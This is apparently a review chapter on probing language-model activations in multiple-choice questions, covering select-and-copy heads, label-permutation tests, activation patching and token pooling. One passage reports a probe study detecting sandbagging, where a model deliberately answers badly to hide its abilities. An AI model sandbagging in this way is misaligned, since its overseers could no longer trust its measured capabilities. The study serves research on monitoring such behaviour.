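### Select-and-copy heads

Some researchers have used attention to the option tokens to get a better answer than the model's own. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) looked for *select-and-copy heads*, which attend from the last token of the prompt to the correct option and copy information from it. They scored each option with the dot product of the head's query at the last token and its key at the option, leaving out the adjustment for position. They call this the QK-score and take the option with the highest score as their answer.

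In most of their experiments, they took the key from the line break after each option. The line break and the full stop before it worked best. The label was almost useless unless the prompt included worked examples, as we would expect if the heads select options by their content. With five examples, some heads did well at the label too, perhaps because they select options differently.

Tulchinskii and colleagues used 5% of the questions to choose the best single head and tested it on the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most reliable heads were in layers 12 to 21 of 32. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for this model. The earlier experiments also used MMLU and HellaSwag. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and in HaluDialogue the model picks the best reply in a conversation.

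| Benchmark | Model's letter, no examples | QK-score, no examples | Corrected letter, no examples | Model's letter, five examples | QK-score, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.4 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 62.0 |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 67.0 |

Without examples in the prompt, the QK-score beat the model's letter choice on all four benchmarks, by nearly 25 points on HellaSwag. Tulchinskii and colleagues take such gains as evidence that the right answer is already present in parts of the model's middle layers but doesn't reach the output.

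A simpler explanation for much of the gain may be that the model's preference for certain letters has not yet affected the result in the middle layers. The "corrected letter" column shows results from PriDe, a method that estimates this preference from a small sample of questions and removes it from the letter probabilities. PriDe doesn't use the option tokens, yet its results are within about 1.3 points of the QK-score on every benchmark. Five worked examples also remove most of the gap, except on HaluDialogue.

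The select-and-copy heads seem to be necessary for answering. When Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of all these heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, accuracy fell almost to chance. As a comparison, they also removed the same number of random heads. More recently, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified four related heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also processes images. It reports that these heads concentrate their attention on one option's label, and that this attention varies with the symbols used as labels.

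The QK-score uses two read positions, so its success doesn't show that the option boundary encodes whether the option is correct. The query comes from the last token, which can attend to the question and all four options. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tested a synthetic task in which the model only had to find a given word among the options, and the best heads scored almost 100%. For this task, the boundary only has to encode which word it follows, because the query can supply the word to look for. Mercury's boundary could likewise encode "Mercury, the innermost planet" without encoding that it is the answer.

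A yes/no probe at the boundaries would test for such a mark better, because its weights are the same for every question and it has no access to the query. If it succeeds, the researcher still has to rule out that it has learned to recognise the wording of correct answers.

### Options that look right

If correct options in a benchmark tend to be longer or more carefully qualified than incorrect ones, a probe can learn this difference in wording and score above chance even if the model has not computed which option is correct. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber) lists such shortcuts among the common faults of multiple-choice datasets.

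Reading at the line break doesn't avoid this problem, because after the first attention layer the line break's vector can contain information about the option's length and wording. Keeping all four options of a question in the same training or test set doesn't solve it either, because if question writers tend to make correct answers longer, that pattern will appear in both sets.

The model may use these cues too. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 language models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options available while they reason. Models trained to reason at length were especially good at using the options to find the answer, for example by elimination. So a probe at the option tokens may correctly detect that the model prefers an option, even when that preference comes from the option's wording rather than from knowledge of the answer.

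A researcher can estimate how much a probe gains from the options' wording by putting the options before the question and training a new probe at the same boundaries. The vectors there contain nothing about the question, so if the correct answers are spread evenly over the list, any accuracy above chance must come from the options, including cues from comparing them, such as one that stands out from those before it. If a probe reaches 80% with the question first and 45% with the options first, much of its success may not depend on the question.

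One can also build a test set in which wording is useless. The planet list can serve for four questions: which planet is closest to the Sun (Mercury), which is the hottest (Venus), which is known as the Red Planet (Mars) and which is known to have life (Earth). A probe that relies only on wording gives the planets the same four scores on every question, so it ranks the same planet first each time and is right once, for a top-1 accuracy of 25%. Its AUC is exactly 0.5, because each planet's score counts once as a correct option and three times as an incorrect one. Scoring higher requires information about how the option relates to the question.

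## How do the two readings differ when one model is probed at both places?

Wong and colleagues probed the same models at the options and at the answer prompt. The correct option's position in the list became decodable as soon as the last option ended, but its letter became decodable only close to the reply. They also patched activations to test which of these signals the models use. Signals at the option boundaries and at the opening bracket affected the answer, but the signal at the end of the options had almost no effect.

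### Models, questions and probes

The study covers two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 28 layers and Qwen3-8B with 36. It uses the 2,365 ARC-Easy questions and 100 colour-copying questions, in which the prompt states a colour and then asks for it. All prompts are laid out like the planet question, so the last token is the bracket, not the colon. The scores here come from the preprint; the paper appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

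The yes/no probe reads at each option boundary, and the four-way probe reads at the blank line or at a token in the answer prompt. The training labels are the correct answers, which differ from the model's choices on a few questions.

Each vector in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 3,072 components, so the four-way probe fits more than 12,000 weights to about 2,128 training questions, while the yes/no probe fits 3,072 weights to about 8,500 options. To limit overfitting, Wong and colleagues penalized large weights and chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, testing several strengths on parts of the data left out of training. The test set has only about 237 questions, so an accuracy of 90% has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way, and small differences between two tokens could be due to chance.

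### Correctness at the option boundaries

The yes/no probes often detected a strong signal at the option boundaries. The effect of depth is clearest on the colour-copying questions, which were not used in training. On these questions, AUC and top-1 accuracy were both 1.0 from about the middle of the network to the end (layers 12 to 27 in Llama and 20 to 35 in Qwen, numbered from 0).

An AUC of 1.0 is hard to reach on these 100 questions because the probe must score each of the 100 correct options above all 300 incorrect ones, which means 30,000 comparisons without an error.

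This transfer counts against one of the shortcuts described earlier. A probe that had only learned that correct science answers tend to be longer would get no help from length when choosing among one-word colours. But if correct ARC-Easy answers also tend to be closely related to the words of their questions, the probe could have learned to detect a match between option and question, whether or not the option is correct. Such a probe could reach 1.0 on the colour questions, because in "This object is white. What color is this object?", the correct colour is the only option that already appears in the question.

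Harder questions could show whether a probe detects matches or correctness. For example, the prompt could say that an object was white until someone painted it blue, ask for its colour now, and offer both white and blue. A probe that detects matches should score the two options about equally, while one that detects correctness should score blue higher.

Wong and colleagues also looked for the signal without training a classifier. They used *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and doesn't use the correct answers. The plots were less clear on ARC-Easy than on the colour questions. At the option labels, there were hints of a separation between correct and incorrect options around layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen, the same layers from which the yes/no probes transferred perfectly. Because a label comes before the option's content,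 any such separation would have to come from elimination or from the label's place in the list, so it is weak evidence that the model judges the option itself.

### The label-permutation test

Wiegreffe and colleagues distinguish choosing an option from matching it to its letter, which researchers call *symbol binding*. In ordinary prompts, each position in the list always has the same letter, so Wong and colleagues applied their four-way probes to prompts with permuted labels. They scored the probes on both the correct option's position and its letter.

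Suppose a question's options are labeled C, A, D, B from top to bottom, and the first option, C, is correct. During training, class 1 stood for both "first" and "A", and class 3 for both "third" and "C". A probe that tracks the place outputs class 1, which is right if the researcher scores it on places and wrong if on letters. A probe that tracks the letter outputs class 3, which is right on letters and wrong on places.

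The table shows what happens to a perfect place-tracking probe under this order of labels.

| Correct option | Probe's class | The class read as a letter | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | A | C |
| Second | 2 | B | A |
| Third | 3 | C | D |
| Fourth | 4 | D | B |

The third and fourth columns never agree because no option keeps its usual letter in the order C, A, D, B. The probe therefore scores 0% on letters, which is worse than guessing. Some other orders leave letters where they were. In A, C, D, B, for instance, the first option is still A. Each option keeps its usual letter in 6 of the 24 possible orders. If the researcher draws a new order at random for each question, a perfect place-tracking probe will match the correct letter 25% of the time, which is chance, even though it finds the correct option every time.

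At the end of the options, the probes clearly followed the position of the correct option rather than its letter. The letter became decodable later, towards the end of the answer prompt. The causal mask can't explain this delay, because all four labels come before the blank line, so a model could in principle work out the letter there. These two models seem to represent the position first.

The test can miss the letter when the probe was trained only on ordinary prompts. Suppose the vector at the blank line contains both the place and the letter of the correct option, and the probe adds 3 points to a class for the correct place and 1 point for the correct letter. On an ordinary prompt, all 4 points go to the same class. With the labels C, A, D, B and the first option correct, class 1 gets 3 points and class 3 gets 1. The probe outputs class 1, which is wrong when scored on letters, even though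 the vector contains the letter. Checking whether the letter is there would require training a new probe to predict the correct letter on prompts whose labels are randomly permuted for each question. Under a fixed order, each place would still go with a single letter, so the probe could predict the letter from the place alone.

On ordinary prompts, a four-way probe at the end of options and one at the bracket can reach the same accuracy and agree on every question, even though the first detects the answer's position and the second detects its letter. If a researcher then tests both on permuted prompts and scores them on letters, the probe at the end of options will seem to no longer detect the answer.

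### The letter that the model is about to write

A probe at the bracket can succeed because the model is preparing its next token, which here is the answer. This makes it hard to tell whether the model has settled on a choice or is only preparing to output one. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two in a different setting, where models reason in writing about several candidates before answering.

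They chose points where a model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named its final answer. They trained two classifiers on the same vectors, one to predict the candidate the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 96.6% for the next candidate, against a baseline of 23.4%, and 22.1% for the final answer, against a baseline of 18.6%. The final answer became much easier to decode just before the model wrote its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared to 85.7% one token before.

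Han and colleagues also found an exception in Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Wong and colleagues used. When the model reasoned at length about MMLU questions, its final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate. Han and colleagues could not tell what reversed the result, because the classifier, the task and the read positions also differed. A probe may therefore succeed because the model is preparing its next word, but that isn't always the main reason.

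In the planet question, this kind of experiment isn't possible at the bracket, because the next token and the final answer are the same letter. At the blank line after the options, the next token is "Answer" in every prompt, so a probe that succeeds there can't be detecting preparation for the next token. In this respect, success at the blank line is better evidence than success at the bracket that the model has evaluated the options.

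Independent evidence indicates that the answer letter reaches the end of the prompt only in later layers. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used science and medicine questions from MMLU and a prompt that ended with "I believe the answer is (". They swapped the labels of the correct option and one incorrect option but left the option texts in place. They then copied the vector at the last token of the ordinary prompt into the prompt with swapped labels, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the vector had almost no effect before layer 17, but at layer 17 it moved the answer sharply towards the original letter.

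The correct content and its place in the list are the same in both prompts, so the change at layer 17 must come from information about the letter. Wong and colleagues also found letter information appearing late, in a larger Llama model with a different template. Neither this result nor the patches on Olmo show when the model picked the option.

Chen and colleagues also found that the last token can hold information about an option before its letter is ready for output. They added a sentence in which the user states a wrong answer. Patching the last token began to change the model's answer at about layer 12, several layers before the logit lens showed any preference for that option's letter. A small set of attention heads produced most of the effect, and mostly the same heads mattered when the user described the wrong answer without using its letter or its words.

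### Patching along a probe direction

To learn whether the model uses what the probes decode, Wong and colleagues compared an original prompt with altered versions of it. Take the planet question, to which the model answers B for Mercury. The prompt can change in two ways:

| Original prompt | Labels moved | Contents moved |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Venus | (B) Venus | (A) Mercury |
| (B) Mercury | (A) Mercury | (B) Venus |
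| (C) Mars | (C) Mars | (C) Mars |
| (D) Earth | (D) Earth | (D) Earth |

The correct letter is A in both altered prompts. The researchers run the altered prompt, replace some of its activations with those from the original run, and measure how far the model moves back towards B. The *faithfulness* score is

F = (z_patched − z_altered) / (z_original − z_altered),

where z is the logit of the original answer, here the letter B. If this logit is 15 in the original run, 10 in the altered run and 14 after the patch, then F = 4/5 = 0.8. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect and a score of 1 means that it restored the logit completely. The score can be negative if the patch lowers the logit further, and it exceeds 1 if the patch raises the logit above its original value. Chen and colleagues used a version of this score based on the difference between the logits of two letters.

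Copying a whole vector transfers everything it contains. To transfer only what the yes/no probe detects, Wong and colleagues changed the vector along the probe's weight vector w and left the rest alone:

h_patched = h_altered + (w·h_original − w·h_altered) w,

where w has length 1. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), h_altered = (1, 2) and h_original = (5, 0). The probe's scores are 2.2 for the altered vector and 3.0 for the original one. The patch adds 0.8 times w and gives (1.48, 2.64), whose score is 0.888 + 2.112 = 3.0. The altered vector now has the original score, and no smaller change could have produced it.

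The patch applies to the line breaks after two options, the correct one and the one that swapped labels or contents with it. Options in the original prompt can be matched to those in the altered prompt by content or by label. Matching by content copies Mercury's score to Mercury, whatever its new label. Matching by label copies option B's score to the new option B, which is Venus in both altered prompts.

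The table gives the faithfulness scores for both ways of matching.

| Model and altered prompt | By content, probe direction | By label, probe direction | By content, whole vector | By label, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, labels moved | −0.01 | 0.870 | 1.02 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, contents moved | −0.281 | 0.747 | 0.702 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-8B, labels moved | 0.047 | 0.450 | 0.760 | 0.717 |
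| Qwen3-8B, contents moved | −0.003 | 0.380 | 0.713 | 0.910 |

Along the probe direction, matching by label restored much of the original answer in Llama and a smaller part in Qwen. Matching by content had no effect, except in one case where it moved the model away from the original answer. Wong and colleagues conclude that the direction is tied to the option's label, and suggest it might help later attention connect the chosen option with its letter.

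### Is the signal about the label or about correctness?

A simpler explanation predicts the same pattern. Suppose the probe direction contains only a mark of correctness, 4 for a correct option and 0 for an incorrect one, and the model outputs the label of the option with the highest mark. In the prompt with moved labels, the marks change as follows.

| Option in the altered prompt | Mark before the patch | After matching by content | After matching by label |
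|---|---|---|---|
| (B) Venus | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (A) Mercury | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (C) Mars | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (D) Earth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's answer | A | A | B |

Matching by content replaces Mercury's mark with the same mark, so the answer stays A and faithfulness is 0. Matching by label moves the mark from Mercury to Venus. Venus is labeled B in this prompt, so the model returns to its original answer and faithfulness is 1. The prompt with moved contents gives the same result, because Mercury is again A and Venus B.

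The scores along the probe direction are therefore what we would expect if the direction had nothing to do with letters. Matching by content provides some evidence against a link. If Mercury's mark had carried the letter B, copying it back to Mercury should have pushed the model towards B, and it did not. Llama's score might be negative because Mercury's mark was stronger in the original prompt than in the altered one, in which case the patch would make the model more confident in A.

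On this reading, the experiment is good evidence for a correct-answer feature, at least when the question comes before the options. Changing one direction at two line breaks was enough to shift most of Llama's answer to a wrong option, so the yes/no probe had found something the model uses. Qwen's scores were lower, so it may also use other information. It may spread its evaluation over several directions, or its attention heads may read the evaluation from the option's content as well as from the line break.

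The whole vectors do seem to contain the letter. When the researchers moved the labels and matched whole vectors by content, faithfulness was 1.02 in Llama and 0.760 in Qwen. The line break after Mercury also follows its label, so the vector there can contain the letter B from the original prompt. Copying that vector to Mercury in the relabeled prompt brings the B along, and the model tends to output B although Mercury is now labeled A. This suggests that the models take the letter at least partly from the option boundary.

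Llama's score of 0.178 is harder to explain. Wong and colleagues moved the contents and matched whole vectors by label, so each original vector went back to the same place in the list, next to the same label. The patch also included the change along the probe direction, which scored 0.747 on its own. Wong and colleagues suggest that replacing the entire vector creates a mismatch with its surroundings, because the line break now follows "Venus" but has the vector of a line break that followed "Mercury". Qwen scored 0.910 on the same patch, so such a mismatch does not harm every model. Wong and colleagues also write that, when the contents moved, whole-vector patches worked much better by content than by label. That is true only of Llama; in Qwen, matching by label worked better.

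### Patching the four-way probe's directions

The four-way probe has a weight vector for each of its classes, so Wong and colleagues patched all the directions that these vectors span:

h_patched = h_altered + P(h_original − h_altered),

where the matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies in those directions and removes the rest. They did this at the end of options and at the tokens of the answer prompt. Faithfulness was negligible at the blank line and at the word "Answer", and rose sharply at the bracket, where it even exceeded 1. The probes at the blank line could find the correct option, but replacing what they read had almost no effect on the letter.

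We would expect high faithfulness at the bracket in late layers, because the letter logits are a linear function of the last vector. The low scores at the blank line should be interpreted more carefully, because the two kinds of altered prompt test different things there.

When only the labels move, Mercury is second in both prompts. If the four-way probe at the blank line tracks position in the list, as the label-permutation test indicates, the patch replaces "second" with "second", and faithfulness should be close to zero whether or not the model uses this information. When the contents move, Mercury is second in the original prompt and first in the altered one. The patch then replaces "first" with "second", and the answer would return to B if the model used this information to look up its letter. So only the low score on prompts with moved contents is evidence against a causal role for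 the signal.

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, found a similar gap between what can be decoded and what affects the output. He asked four models open questions with recurring answers, such as the country a person is a citizen of, and compared the vector at the last prompt token with the average vector for each answer. In every model, the share of questions whose vector was closest to the average for the model's own answer jumped at a single layer. One layer before the jump, that share was 28% to 35%, against 6% to 8% when he shuffled the answers. Yet moving the vector of a wrongly answered question towards the average for the right answer corrected at most 1% of errors before the jump, compared with 83% to 97% late in the network.

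Rana suggests, but has not tested, that the answer reaches the last token only at the jump and overwrites anything added earlier. Something similar could happen at the blank line in the planet question. After a patch at layer 15, attention in layer 16 can collect information from the option tokens again. Those tokens still belong to the altered prompt, so they could restore "first" and undo the patch.

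### How the patching results fit together

Wong and colleagues propose that the model evaluates each option at its boundary, picks a winner shortly after the last option, and converts the winner to a letter at the answer prompt. Their probes support this order. The patches support the first and last steps, since the marks at the option boundaries and the letter at the bracket both affect the answer. They don't show that the model uses the winner at the blank line.

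One possibility is that the attention heads at the bracket read the marks directly from the option boundaries and attend to the highest. The model would then choose at the bracket, as earlier studies of circuits at the last token suggest, but it would base the choice on evaluations it made while reading the options. The information at the blank line would be a copy that later computation does not need.

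A four-way probe can succeed at the blank line even if the model has only collected a mark for each option and never compared them, because the probe can do the comparison itself. Suppose the vector at the blank line contains four separate marks, 0.2 for Venus, 0.9 for Mercury, 0.1 for Mars and 0.3 for Earth. The probe can learn one weight vector to read each mark, then choose Mercury because its mark is the largest. A linear probe has too little power to work out which planet is closest to the Sun, but it can make this comparison because a four-way classifier works by picking the largest of four numbers.

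Alternatively, the model might use the winner at the blank line but represent it in directions that the probe did not learn. Patching the whole vector at the blank line would test this. Another experiment would block attention from the answer prompt to the blank line in one run and to the option boundaries in another. If only the first block changed the answer, the model would depend on a summary at the blank line, whereas if only the second did, the blank line would be unnecessary.

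The patches are also hard to compare directly because they differ in size. The yes/no patch changes one direction at two tokens, and the four-way patch changes several directions at one token. Wong and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into differences between the two. The number of directions probably doesn't explain the failure at the blank line, because the four-way patch changes more of them. The number of tokens might, if the model keeps the same information in several places and a patch has to change most of those places.

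### How far the results extend

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B respond differently to whole-vector patches, so the details may well differ in larger models too. Symbol binding in particular depends on the model, and it differed between the two sizes of Chinchilla. The delay between place and letter could be shorter in a model that binds letters easily, or begin at a different token.

All the prompts used one template, which put the question before the options and used a bracket to make the model answer immediately with a letter. If the options came first, the marks at the option boundaries could not depend on the question. Wong and colleagues also expect that models might use other strategies when a prompt asks for an explanation or the text of the answer.

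They did not measure biases towards long options or certain places in the list, nor how many of a model's errors come from binding and how many from a lack of knowledge. ARC-Easy is a poor place to look for binding errors because the models get few of its questions wrong. A harder benchmark with permuted labels would give more. If the probe at the end of options found the correct place and the model then output another option's letter, that would suggest a binding error. However, a probe trained on correct answers might also find the right option when the model had ranked another one higher. A prediction probe would help to separate these cases if it were trained to predict the place of the option the model chose, using only questions where the model followed every change of labels.

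## What is gained or lost by pooling over many tokens?

Pooling makes a signal easier to detect when many tokens carry it, and harder when only a few do. On multiple-choice questions, it can also hide which option the signal belongs to. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token avoids some of these losses, but it can compute comparisons between options that the model itself has not computed.

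### Three ways to combine tokens

Take a span of n tokens with vectors h_1 to h_n. *Mean pooling* averages the probe's scores:

s_mean = (1/n) Σ_j w·h_j = w·((1/n) Σ_j h_j).

Scoring every token and averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the vectors and scoring the average, unless the probe applies a sigmoid to each score before averaging. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token, which makes it possible to display each word's score.

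*Max pooling* keeps only the highest score:

s_max = max_j w·h_j.

*Attention-weighted pooling* learns two vectors, q to set the weights and v to compute the scores:

α_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_i exp(q·h_i), and s_att = Σ_j α_j (v·h_j).

This works like an attention head with a single query that is the same for every text. An *attention probe* is not a linear function of the activations, because its attention weights depend on them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) first pass each vector through a small neural network and then add up several such heads, which makes the probe even more powerful.

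Suppose the five tokens of the Mercury option, from the opening bracket to the line break, score 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 2.0. Mean pooling gives 0.6 and max pooling gives 2.0. If q·h is 2 at the line break and 0 elsewhere, attention-weighted pooling gives the line break a weight of 0.65 and the other tokens 0.09 each, for a pooled score of about 1.4.

### One informative token among a hundred

Suppose that one token in a text of 100 carries a signal: its score is 3 standard deviations higher, on average, in positive examples than in negative ones. The other 99 scores are noise with the same standard deviation. If the noise is normally distributed, a separation of d standard deviations gives

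AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that reads only the informative token has d = 3 and an AUC of 0.98.

Averaging over 100 tokens divides the signal by 100, from 3 to 0.03. If the noise is independent from token to token, its standard deviation falls only by a factor of √100 = 10, from 1 to 0.1. The separation falls to 0.03/0.1 = 0.3 and the AUC to 0.58, not much better than guessing.

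If m of the n tokens carry the same signal, the separation after averaging is 3m/√n. This exceeds the single-token separation of 3 when m is greater than √n. Averaging therefore helps in a text of 100 tokens if more than 10 carry the signal, and in the five-token Mercury option if at least three do. If only the line break carries the signal, averaging over the option lowers the AUC from 0.98 to 0.83.

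Max pooling does better than averaging when one token in 100 is informative, with an AUC of about 0.80. It still loses accuracy because the highest of 100 noise scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, nearly as high as the signal. An attention probe can do almost as well as reading the informative token alone, with a separation of 2.98 if it always gives that token half the weight and spreads the rest evenly. But it has to learn from the training data how to recognise the token.

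Real activations are not independent. Attention copies information between tokens, so two vectors from the same text often share the same topic, style or format. If every pair of noise scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n−1)ρ)/n instead of 1/n. Even a small correlation makes a large difference:

| Tokens with the signal, out of 100 | Separation and AUC, independent noise | Separation and AUC, correlation of 0.1 |
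|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, AUC 0.58 | 0.09, AUC 0.53 |
| 10 | 3.0, AUC 0.98 | 0.91, AUC 0.74 |
| 30 | 9.0, AUC above 0.99 | 2.7, AUC 0.97 |
| 100 | 30, AUC above 0.99 | 9.1, AUC above 0.99 |

With this correlation, averaging beats the single token only when more than 33 tokens carry the signal. But attention can also spread the signal itself. Once the model has evaluated an option, later tokens can pick up the result, so more tokens may be informative than it first appears. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each vector holds only a compressed and filtered version of the earlier text, so pooling may recover information that no single token retains.

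### Pooling over the whole list of options

Suppose the model writes a 1 at the boundary of the correct option and a 0 at the boundaries of the other three. The average of the four values is 0.25 whichever option is correct, and the maximum is always 1. Either pooled value shows that the model has marked an option, but a four-way probe can't use it to identify which one. The probe could do so only if the boundary vectors also contained a signal that combined position and correctness, such as "second and correct".

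To find out which option the model favours, a researcher should pool within each option and compare the four results. Pooling over the whole list loses less information when the target is a property of the whole question, such as how likely the model is to get it wrong.

### Comparisons on ordinary text

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compare pooling rules most directly, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it for truthfulness in TruthfulQA answers and for sentiment in Yelp reviews. They pooled over the answer tokens for truthfulness and over the whole review for sentiment. The table gives the AUC at the last token and the change under the other two rules.

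| Concept and model | Last token | Change with max pooling | Change with mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the last token was significantly better than averaging in 8 of the 12 cases and never significantly worse. The small gains from averaging on sentiment were not significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm there because a review expresses sentiment throughout. But the truth of an answer may depend on its last few words.

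The max-pooling results are limited because Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probe's direction to last-token vectors and then applied it to every token. For mean pooling, they fitted a new direction to the averaged vectors. Max pooling might do better with a direction fitted to all the tokens, which they did not try. The experiment also concerns concepts in ordinary text. Each TruthfulQA answer appeared alone after the question, so the model had no list of options to compare or letter to choose.

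Other pooling rules work better on other tasks. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to find conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Probes on the last token did consistently poorly, while an attention probe did best, only slightly ahead of mean pooling. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Max pooling came close to the best methods on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few specific words were enough to show whether the stakes were high.

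EleutherAI found that mean-pooled probes beat last-token probes on one collection of text-classification datasets and lost to them on another. Attention probes mostly matched whichever was better, and they were not clearly better than last-token probes on the second collection. An attention probe can imitate a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the last token, but training is not guaranteed to find that solution.

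*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention probes did worse than mean pooling at detecting unsafe responses from activations re-expressed relative to a set of reference examples. The attention probes stayed well behind on long responses even after the researchers balanced the classes. The two methods performed similarly on ordinary activations from a single model.

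Attention probes that work well on short texts can also work less well on long ones. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, where the harmful part may be a small fraction of a long prompt. They found that attention weighting raised too many false alarms on long prompts, so they replaced it with the highest score from each head to keep harmless text from diluting the signal.

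### Pooling and the format of a response

A format difference between training and test data can affect one pooling rule but not another. An experiment from September 2026 tested whether a deception probe could recognise *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately answers badly to hide what it can do. The experimenter trained the probe on 287 role-playing dialogues and tested it on 912 existing responses to multiple-choice questions, using activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

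One version of the probe averaged over the whole response, and another averaged over the last four tokens. The experimenter then replaced each response with a fixed sentence that stated the same selected answer and tested both versions again.

| Tokens averaged | AUC on original responses | AUC on the fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

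An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest responses above deceptive ones. On the original responses, averaging over all tokens gave an AUC below 0.5, while averaging over only the last four gave one slightly above it. Switching to the fixed sentence raised one AUC and lowered the other.

The experimenter trained a new probe for each pooling rule, so the rows differ in the probe's weights as well as in the tokens it reads. The fixed sentence changed more than the format, because it also removed the reasoning that had justified the labels "honest" and "deceptive". The experiment shows that the result depends on the whole pooling procedure, but not which part is responsible. The probes also read tokens in the response, where the model has already stated its answer.

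### An audit of six read positions

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, compared several read positions on multiple-choice questions. They used Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, eight datasets, three prompt templates and several orders of the options. With sparse autoencoders, they broke each vector into features, and they recorded the highest activation of each feature anywhere in a span:

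A(f) = max over tokens t in the span of a(t, f).

A linear classifier then predicted from up to 1,000 features whether the model's answer was wrong. This differs from finding the correct option, because a probe could detect that a question is difficult without any information about its answer. Another classifier predicted whether the *margin*, the correct letter's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong letters, was low (at most 0.5) or high (at least 2). The table shows the average AUC for each position.

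| Read position | Wrong or right answer | Low or high margin | Needs the correct answer to find the span? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final prompt token | 0.715 | 0.739 | No |
| Question | 0.569 | 0.558 | No |
| All options together | 0.662 | 0.720 | No |
| Generated reasoning | 0.740 | 0.749 | No |
| Text of the correct option | 0.746 | 0.836 | Yes |
| Text of the strongest wrong option | 0.694 | 0.801 | Yes |

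Among the prompt positions that do not require knowing the correct answer, the final prompt token did best. But its comparison with the options involves a difference in pooling as well as position. The final prompt token needs no pooling, whereas max pooling over all the options discards which option a feature came from. Separate readings at the four option boundaries might have done better. The generated reasoning is also a special case because, in one of the two response modes that produced it, the model gave its answer letter before explaining it.

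### Spans chosen by the correct answer

The scores in the last two rows of the table are high partly because locating the span requires knowing the correct answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore label these positions "oracle" and keep them separate.

Suppose the model's activations mark the option it is going to choose but contain nothing about whether that choice is right. In the planet question, the researcher reads the span of Mercury because the answer key says Mercury is correct. If that span carries the mark, the model is about to answer correctly, and if it doesn't, the model is about to make an error. The probe can therefore predict every error, even though the model has no internal sign of having made one, because the researcher used the correct answer to choose where to read.

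The strongest wrong option leaks the answer in the same way. The model chose this option when it was wrong and ranked it second when it was right, so a probe that detects the model's top choice can again separate errors from correct answers.

On some datasets, a probe can predict errors from the option's wording alone. In FEVER, the model judges whether a claim is supported, refuted or lacks enough information, so the options are the same for every question. If a model always answered "supported", a probe at the correct option could predict every error by checking whether that option's text was "supported". The AUC for predicting errors on FEVER was 0.910 at the correct option, compared with 0.630 at the final prompt token. The 1-billion-parameter model answered only 34% of these questions correctly, about chance for three options, so knowledge of the claims probably doesn't explain the high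 AUC.

A researcher can avoid the leak by reading every option in the same way or by reading only the option the model chose, since neither requires the answer key. Pooling over the correct option is still useful for studying how the model represents an option known to be correct, but the resulting probe's accuracy does not estimate how well a probe could find the answer or detect an error on a new question.

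### What the artifact screen removes

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also checked whether features responded to something other than errors. They scored each feature on how strongly its activation depended on four things: the correct answer's letter, the prompt template, the order of the options, and properties of the text such as topic or length. They excluded any feature that was above the 80th percentile among features in the same setting on any of these scores.

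Of 81,304 candidate features from the positions that need no answer key, 2,205 passed this screen and met several other requirements, such as being useful on at least two datasets. The researchers also adapted an existing method, HalluSAE, which selects features at the final prompt token. Of the 711 features it used, 95.5% failed the screen in every setting where it had selected them.

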